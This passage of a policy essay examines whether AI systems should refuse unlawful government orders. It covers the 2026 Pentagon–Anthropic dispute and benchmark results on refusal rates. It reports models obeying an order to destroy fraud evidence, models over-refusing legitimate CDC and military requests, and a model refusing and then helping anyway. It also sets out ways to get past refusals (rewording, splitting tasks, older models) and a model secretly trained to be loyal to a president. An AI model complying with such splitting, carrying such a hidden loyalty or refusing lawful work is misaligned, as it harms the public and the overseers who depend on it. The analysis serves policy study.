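In 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic fought over who sets such limits. The dispute began the previous autumn, when the department wanted to offer Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

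In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to either blacklist the company or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the company's usage limits.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. No American company had received it before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

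The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results so far. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26, though Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* noted that the department could still choose other suppliers. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the statute. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough reason to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk.

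Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The government's argument is serious, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and Congress, not a supplier, is supposed to decide what surveillance is legal. The military also shouldn't have to seek a company's approval in the middle of a war, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told him officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed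 an exception to one of its limits.

The argument supports buying from another company much better than it supports blacklisting Anthropic. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. The department also had alternatives, since OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break.

Anthropic's limits were also weaker than a veto because they existed only in a contract. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see the instructions it received, change the model or shut it down. The government version included software that scored each instruction for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

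Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, whereas at a federal lab the people on both sides of that negotiation would work for the president. An "any lawful use" rule would forbid the search of sixty opponents if the statute banned it, but the executive branch's lawyers would normally decide whether it did. Anthropic's two limits would not have helped much either, because a search of sixty people is hardly mass surveillance.

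### How often models refuse

Today's models are inconsistent about refusing to help people gain power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) gave 24 American and Chinese models 576 requests that would shift power in settings such as offices, markets and governments. The models refused 3.1% of requests that would give the user power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those that would take power from someone else without giving the user any, and 23.6% of those that would transfer power from someone else to the user. In this last group, they refused 13.8% of requests that targeted an individual and 41.3% of those that targeted a whole society.

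A low refusal rate is not necessarily a failure, because the requests mentioned no illegal methods and wanting a rival's job is legal. The models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. But the pattern is discouraging for the search of sixty opponents, which harms individuals one by one. Refusal rates for the power-shifting requests ranged from about 1% to about 35% across models, so a president who could choose the model would easily find a compliant one.

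AI models differ more in how they respond to clearly criminal orders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times in a scenario where a company's chief executive told an AI agent to delete evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time and Grok-4 obeyed half the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. Newer models have replaced most of these, but the result suggests that whether a model reliably refuses depends heavily on what its developer wants.

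An AI system may also refuse a request and then provide the help it refused. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a researcher asked ChatGPT about a government tool for suppressing protests. ChatGPT declined to help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how such a system would combine facial recognition, phone data and social media to find the organisers.

Models seem better at judging what is lawful than at acting lawfully. The best models correctly answered about 95% of the questions on military law in *ARMOR 2025* (2026). In the 136 combat scenarios of *WARBENCH* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92% for compliance with the law of war, while a small Llama model scored 31%. How often a model refused was unrelated to how lawfully it acted when it answered. A test for the lab should therefore examine what the system does across a whole task, not just how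 often it refuses.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) gave AI agents commercial tasks that they could complete legally or illegally, and found that violations rose sharply when the user pressured the agents.

An aide whose unlawful order is refused could reword it and try again. Suppose the system refuses 95% of attempts to order a banned search, and the attempts are independent. After 14 attempts, the aide has a 51% chance of at least one success, and after 45 attempts a 90% chance. If the refusal rate were 99.9%, the aide would need 693 attempts for a 50% chance, but another AI system could write those in minutes. The lab's software should therefore suspend a user's access after the first refusal of a banned search and let only an outside reviewer restore it. The chance of success would then stay at 5%, or 0.1% for the better system.

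### Objections to a system that can refuse a president

In his later article on congressional approval, O'Keefe concedes that the proposal has a weakness, because the law will always have gaps and clever AI systems will be good at finding them. A law-following system asked to hurt the president's critics might look for a legal way to do it. Developers could also train a system to avoid such schemes because they are wrong, but then someone has to choose its values, and half the country may distrust whoever does. O'Keefe would let Congress judge each system's "character" before approving it. That might screen out systems that readily look for legal ways to do harm, but it depends on Congress having good tests.

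People also disagree about what the law requires. If the system had to accept the attorney general's legal opinions, a president could overcome a refusal with a memo from the attorney general. If it didn't have to accept them, the president would object that a machine was overruling the executive's interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think a mandate would survive that objection, but they want a stronger argument ready for the current Supreme Court.

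One such argument is that Congress decides what equipment it will pay for. A system that refuses to run a search doesn't stop the president from concluding that the search is legal, or from asking human investigators to carry it out. As with the other checks, this argument is weaker for military operations. The statute could also limit firm refusals to acts it explicitly bans, and have the system ask a court for authorization when the law is unclear.

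Hegseth's complaint about a veto also applies to AI systems, and in one respect more strongly. When an official wrongly refuses an order, someone else can usually carry it out, but if every agency used the same model, a mistaken refusal could stop a lawful policy across the government at once. Anyone who could change how the model interprets the law would also have great power. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a single district judge whose ruling would bind every system at once, and suggests that panels of three randomly chosen judges could hear such disputes. A short list of refusals enacted by Congress would at least have more democratic authority than one written by a company.

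Refusals could be deadly in war. *ARMOR 2025* found few refusals, but they tended to occur in high-stakes cases, such as questions about when troops may open fire or how to treat detainees. In *WARBENCH*, models available only through their developers refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, apparently because of filters for sensitive topics. Civilian agencies have had milder trouble. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

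These are good reasons to test military systems separately and remove crude filters, but much weaker reasons to remove a ban on searching domestic opponents' records, because such searches would rarely come up in battle. Soldiers must also disobey plainly criminal orders, so a system that never refused would be more obedient than the law allows a soldier to be.

The last objection is that obedience to law can serve a tyrant. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused political requests targeting China at a rate 62 percentage points higher than those targeting a foreign country. A president could likewise train the lab's model to refuse requests from people investigating the White House. Congress can reduce this danger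 by requiring the system to obey the laws that restrain officials, without making it enforce every law against citizens. Congress should also have outsiders test whether the system refuses one side more than the other.

### What the system would see in each case

The search of sixty opponents is the easiest case if the engineer enters the whole list at once, because a well-designed system would refuse to search sixty names without a court order. It might not refuse if the engineer submitted the names one at a time, each as a routine fraud check. A system that kept a record of earlier requests would be more likely to detect the pattern, but a spy could steal that record, which would include sensitive investigations.

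The party campaign would also be easy to recognise, because the messages would urge people to vote for the president's party. If the political director instead asked for messages giving public information about a new benefit, the system would need the list of recipients to detect that they were going only to thirty close districts. A filter that checked this list would help more than a model that checked the wording.

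A system that refuses unlawful instructions could still help the aide find a neutral-looking audit rule that catches more critics than supporters. The system might refuse if the aide asked whether each rule would do this. But the aide could ask only for ten thousand audit rules and the organisations each would select, then work out the organisations' politics on another computer. No single instruction would be unlawful on its face. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests models in simulated conflicts, argues that refusing explicit violations may not be enough, because real decisions also involve grey areas. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless-looking requests that they could carry out legally or illegally, and the lab should test its own system in the same way.

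In the private trade, the aide may be allowed to read the forecast, and the system would not detect what happened afterwards. Before the official release, the system could refuse to show the forecast to anyone except a short list of people who need it. If the aide were on that list, the system would still show them the forecast.

An AI system that does much of the training work could refuse to write the examples that make the next model loyal to the president. Its refusal would partly replace that of human engineers, and it could block the order before anyone outside the lab was at risk. But the head of training could divide the work into innocent-looking pieces, as with human staff, or give it to an older model with fewer safeguards. If the attempt succeeded, the new model might still refuse unlawful orders from everyone except the president. It would then pass any test that didn't include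 an order appearing to come from the president.
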